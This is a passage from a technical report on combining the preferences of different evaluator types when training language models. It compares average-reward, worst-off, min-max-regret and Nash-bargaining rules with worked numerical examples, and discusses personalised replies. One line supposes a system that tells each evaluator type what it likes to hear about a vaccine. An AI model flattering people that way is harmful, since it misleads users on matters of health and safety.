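| A question about what happened | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 1 |

The faith-based reply has the highest average reward. Secular comfort gives the highest reward to whichever type is worse off. The question has the smallest maximum regret, since each type loses only 1 compared with its best reply. No reply is worse than another for both types, so agreement between the types cannot rule any of them out.

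Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off. The score of a reply is

(1/α) · log(average of e^(α · r) over all evaluators).

As α approaches zero, the score becomes the average reward, and as α becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest reward. In the example, the highest-scoring reply is the faith-based one at α = 0, the question at α = −0.2 and secular comfort at α = −0.5. Park and colleagues support this family of scores with axioms from social choice theory, such as treating all evaluators alike, but the axioms do not determine α.

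### Why a free constant leaves only weighted sums

Because comparisons leave a free constant in each type's reward function, adding 2 or 4 to all of type 2's rewards does not change the data. The table shows which reply each rule then selects:

| Added to type 2's rewards | Highest average | Best for the worse-off type | Highest product of rewards | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
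| 0 | Faith | Secular | Secular | Question |
| 2 | Faith | Question | Question | Question |
| 4 | Faith | Faith | Faith | Question |

The product of rewards is a simple form of Nash welfare, a standard compromise between total reward and equality. Both this rule and the worst-off rule can select any of the three replies, depending on a number that the data cannot determine.

Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem affects every rule except a weighted sum, among rules that score each reply using only the types' rewards for that reply. Let f be such a rule, let r and s be the lists of the types' rewards for two replies, and let c be a list of constants, one for each type. Training weighs differences in score against the penalty for changing the model, so these differences must not depend on c:

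f(r + c) − f(s + c) = f(r) − f(s).

Choosing c = −s gives f(r − s) − f(0) = f(r) − f(s). If we define g(r) = f(r) − f(0), then g(r − s) = g(r) − g(s), so g is additive. A continuous additive function is linear, so f must be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. The argument assumes that replies vary enough for the rewards to take any value in an interval.

Shirali and colleagues state their theorem for rankings. A ranking alone would also be consistent with any increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its exponential, but that function would put the replies in the same order.

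The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving all the weight to type 1 and none to type 2 satisfies it as well as the average does. Shirali and colleagues favour the average because any other weights treat people unequally, which they think needs a strong justification. They accept that a policymaker might have one, such as wanting to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives another argument for weighted sums. It assumes that each person, and society as a whole, has preferences between gambles that satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. If society is also indifferent whenever everyone in it is, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aouad and colleagues use this theorem to justify the average reward, but they note that their rewards describe definite outcomes, not gambles. The difference matters because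 Harsanyi's utilities measure how much risk a person would accept for a better outcome, while Bradley–Terry rewards measure how consistently a person chooses that outcome.

### Comparing rewards between people

The constant is free only if evaluators make comparisons. Approval rates have a natural zero, so the worst-off rule gives a definite answer. With the approval rates at the start of the report, it selects the question, which 65% of each type approve. But a difference in strictness between the types can then change which reply the rule selects, just as the free constant can. If type 2 evaluators had the same tastes but approved all three replies 30 percentage points less often, the rule would select secular comfort, their favourite.

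A shared benchmark can also fix the constant. Aouad and colleagues assume an outside option with a reward of zero for everyone. Here, that option could be getting no reply, and comparing each reply with it would show how much each type gains from the reply. But no choice data can test whether getting no reply leaves both types equally well off.

The unit of reward is a harder problem because it comes from the noise in people's choices. One way to derive the Bradley–Terry model is to suppose that an evaluator adds a random error to each reward and picks the reply with the higher total. We can then infer from the choices only the size of the reward differences relative to the errors. To obtain rewards, Aouad and colleagues assume that everyone's errors have the same spread.

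Suppose type 2's errors are half as large as type 1's, perhaps because type 2 evaluators read the replies more carefully. The fitted rewards for type 2 would then double from 1, 3 and 2 to 2, 6 and 4. The average rewards become 3.8 for the faith-based reply, 4.2 for secular comfort and 4.0 for the question, so secular comfort now wins. The average gives type 2 evaluators more influence because they choose more consistently, even though their preferences are no stronger than before.

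The proof by Shirali and colleagues assumes that the unit of each type's rewards is known. If the unit were as undetermined as the additive constant, even the average reward would fail, because rescaling one type's rewards can reverse the average's ranking. Only a rule that followed one type and ignored the other would still work. The average is therefore well defined only if we assume that equally consistent choices express equally strong preferences.

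The noise also affects what pooled training learns. Halpern and colleagues note that different assumptions about noise lead to different objectives. In the earlier example with replies y1, y2 and y3, Shirali and colleagues show that when evaluators see all three replies equally often, doubling the scale of everyone's noise reverses the pooled ranking of y1 and y2 without changing the average rewards.

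If decisiveness brings influence, evaluators also have a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that under pooled training with Bradley–Terry evaluators, people can gain by answering more decisively than they feel. Rules that focus on the lowest score can be even easier to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, evaluators report probabilities for two answers. One evaluator gives the first answer 60% and the second 40%, while all the others give them 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%. Honest reports give the first answer 33%. If the dissenter instead reports about 87% and 13%, the first answer gets 60%, which matches the dissenter's true preference.

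### The case for worst-case rules

A high average can hide a large loss for a small group. If a type makes up 5% of evaluators, a reply that lowers the reward of each by 10 units still raises the average if everyone else gains 0.6. Rules that protect the worst-off type prevent this because they apply regardless of the type's size.

The worst-off rule would accept a loss of 10 units for 95% of people to gain 0.1 for the other 5%, provided that the smaller type remained worse off. It also favours types that are hard to please, whose rewards are low whatever the system does. Regret avoids this by measuring each type's loss against the best that type could get. But a type for which every reply is bad has little regret, so it gets little help.

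Chidambaram and colleagues use expectation–maximisation to fit one model for each type, then combine the models by looking for the shared policy with the smallest maximum regret across types. A type's regret is the expected reward of its own best policy minus that of the shared policy. Their practical algorithm starts with equal weights on the types and trains for a few batches. It then measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the types with higher regret, and repeats.

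They tested this on the simulated citizens of four countries and on the invented personalities described earlier:

| Method | Largest regret, opinion polls | Largest regret, personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Min–max regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One pooled model | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Equal mixture of the per-type models | 3.54 | 6.26 |

Compared with pooled training, the method reduces the largest regret by 46% on the opinion data and 17% on the personality data. Chidambaram and colleagues say the method almost halves regret on the personality data, but this is true only relative to the equal mixture.

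On the opinion data, the method gives three of the four groups a regret of zero, but these groups may not all get their favourite replies. Regret compares the shared policy with each type's own policy, which gives up some reward to stay close to the starting model. The shared policy can therefore earn more reward than a type's own policy, and the researchers count the resulting negative regret as zero.

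The regrets also come from the fitted models, which the method assumes represent the real types. In the personality test, they did so only roughly. A low maximum regret among fitted types therefore doesn't guarantee a low regret for every real group.

Mistakes in identifying types matter more under worst-case rules than under averaging. If 2% of evaluators click carelessly and the learner mistakes them for a type, they get about 2% of the weight in an average but could determine the result under a min–max rule. Small types are also the hardest to measure accurately, so a min–max rule may rely most on the least certain reward function.

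### Whether regret escapes the constant problem

Regret does not depend on the free constant. Adding 4 to all of type 2's rewards raises the reward for its favourite reply as much as the others, so the differences stay the same. The theorem by Shirali and colleagues covers only rules that score a reply from the rewards for that reply alone. Regret also uses the reward for each type's favourite reply, so the theorem does not rule it out. They note that the Borda count falls outside the theorem for a similar reason.

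The disadvantage is that the choice depends on which other replies are available. Suppose the system can also offer a long prayer, with a reward of 7 for type 1 and −3 for type 2. Type 1's regret is now 2 for the faith-based reply, 4 for secular comfort and 3 for the question. Type 2's regret is 6 for the prayer and unchanged for the other replies. The largest regret for each of the first three replies is now type 1's, and the largest for the prayer is type 2's. The rule therefore switches from the question to the faith-based reply, even though the added prayer is not chosen. The average and the worst-off rule make the same choices as before.

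Regret also depends on the unit used for each type's rewards. If type 2's fitted rewards doubled, its regret for the question would rise from 1 to 2, and the question would tie with secular comfort. Any further increase would put secular comfort ahead.

A form of Nash bargaining that Park and colleagues discuss avoids both problems. It scores each reply by multiplying together each person's gain over their worst available reply. Subtracting the worst reward removes the constant, and changing one type's unit multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the original example, the question wins with 1 × 1 = 1, since each of the other replies gives one type no gain. But this rule also depends on the available replies. After the prayer is added, the worst reward for type 2 falls to −3, and the faith-based reply wins with 2 × 4 = 8 against 1 × 5 = 5 for the question.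 A developer who measures rewards from a reference point no longer needs the constant, but must justify the reference point.

### Reweighting individual labels

A developer who has chosen an objective must still train the model to follow it. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which objectives ordinary reward training can reach if the developer changes how much each person's answers count. They assume everyone's rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

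If the weights can vary by person and by question, training can reach any weighted average of the population's preferences. This is because, for each question, the target reward function implies a win rate for the first reply that lies between the win rates of the people who like that reply most and least. A suitable mix of these two people's answers gives exactly that rate.

In the example, the average reward of the faith-based reply is 0.4 higher than that of secular comfort, so the target win rate is σ(0.4), or 59.9%. Type 1 evaluators prefer the faith-based reply with probability 88.1%, and type 2 evaluators with probability 11.9%. To reach the target, the developer must give type 1's answers 63% of the weight in this comparison. When the faith-based reply is compared with the question, the correct weight is 61%. Using the true shares of 60% and 40% in every comparison would not give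 the average reward.

If everyone's answers count equally, as in anonymous training, the population's win rates match at most one reward function, apart from differences the comparisons cannot detect. They may not match any, because a mixture of two types generally does not follow a single Bradley–Terry model.

The result applies to exact matches. Without one, the pooled model is a compromise that can change with the mix of questions, as the earlier examples with extra alternatives showed. The developer also needs to know people's preferences before calculating the correct weights. Recovered types could supply them, because the calculation above uses only the two reward functions.

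The same framework can protect individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising total reward subject to a minimum for each person amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. They tested such minimums on preferences estimated from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Without them, both the policy with the highest average reward and pooled training left some people worse off than choosing between replies at random would have. Guaranteeing a minimum prevented losses beyond the chosen limit but lowered the average reward, mainly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced the reward for everyone else.

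### One compromise or a reply for each type

The three rules lead to different choices because both types must get the same reply. If the system knows each person's type, it can send type 1 the faith-based reply and type 2 secular comfort. The average reward is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, neither type has any regret, and the worse-off type gets 3, the most it can get. All three rules lead to this policy, so the developer does not have to choose among the rules.

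The system can also learn a person's type during a conversation, as in the earlier three-step example. Suppose it identifies the type correctly 80% of the time. Type 1 evaluators then receive an average reward of 4.6, and type 2 evaluators 2.6. The overall average is 3.8, which is higher than for any single reply, and each type's regret is only 0.4. But secular comfort for everyone is still better under the worst-off rule, because it gives type 2 a reward of 3 rather than 2.6.

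If the system cannot identify types, it can compromise by drawing a random person for each request and giving the reply that person would choose, a policy that Wojtowicz and colleagues study. In the example, it sends the faith-based reply 60% of the time and secular comfort 40% of the time, which earns type 1 an average of 4.2 and type 2 an average of 1.8. Nobody can gain from misreporting their preferences, because a person's report matters only when the system draws that person. But when a small group strongly opposes something that the majority mildly prefers, this policy can lose almost all of the attainable average reward. The loss was limited in the four real datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues examined.

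Adapting to each person is not always possible or desirable. Wojtowicz and colleagues include decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, where one choice affects several people with conflicting preferences. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better when accuracy or safety matters more than individual taste. A system that tells each type of evaluator what they like to hear about a vaccine would have low regret but could do a lot of harm.

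### What the statistics cannot settle

The type share describes the people who gave feedback, who may differ from the people the system affects. If 60% of annotators but only 40% of users belong to type 1, the average reward among users is 2.6 for the faith-based reply, 3.0 for secular comfort and 2.8 for the question. A system trained to maximise the annotators' average would send the faith-based reply, which has the lowest average among users. A developer can correct the shares by surveying users, but the survey would miss people who are affected by the system without using it, such as a patient whose doctor relies on it.

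Even accurate shares may not be the right voting weights. Counting each person equally, counting each message equally and giving more weight to people with more at stake can lead to different choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that pooled training already sets such weights through the choice of annotators, usually without stating them. Their method makes the weights explicit, but they leave open who should set them.

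A recovered type may also not correspond to a group with a claim to fair treatment. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably form a continuum, and defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. But an approximation can predict choices well and still hide people who need protection. In the example, type 2's reward of 2 for the question could be an average of 4 for half its members and 0 for the other half. The combined type has a regret of 1 for the question, but the members who dislike it have a regret of 3. Treating the halves as separate types would change the min–max choice from the question to secular comfort.

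Finally, some disagreements have a correct answer, and one side is mistaken. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists other sources of disagreement that developers should not treat as noise, namely ambiguity, different interpretations and different values. Suppose one type of evaluator approves replies that give the current safe dose of a medicine, and another approves replies that give an outdated, dangerous dose. The covariance method would separate these types just as it separates religious and secular evaluators, and the reward functions would not show that one type is wrong. Averaging the reward functions would give weight to the dangerous dose, and a worst-case rule could give it even more. Only medical evidence can show that the developer should correct the second type instead of compromising with it.
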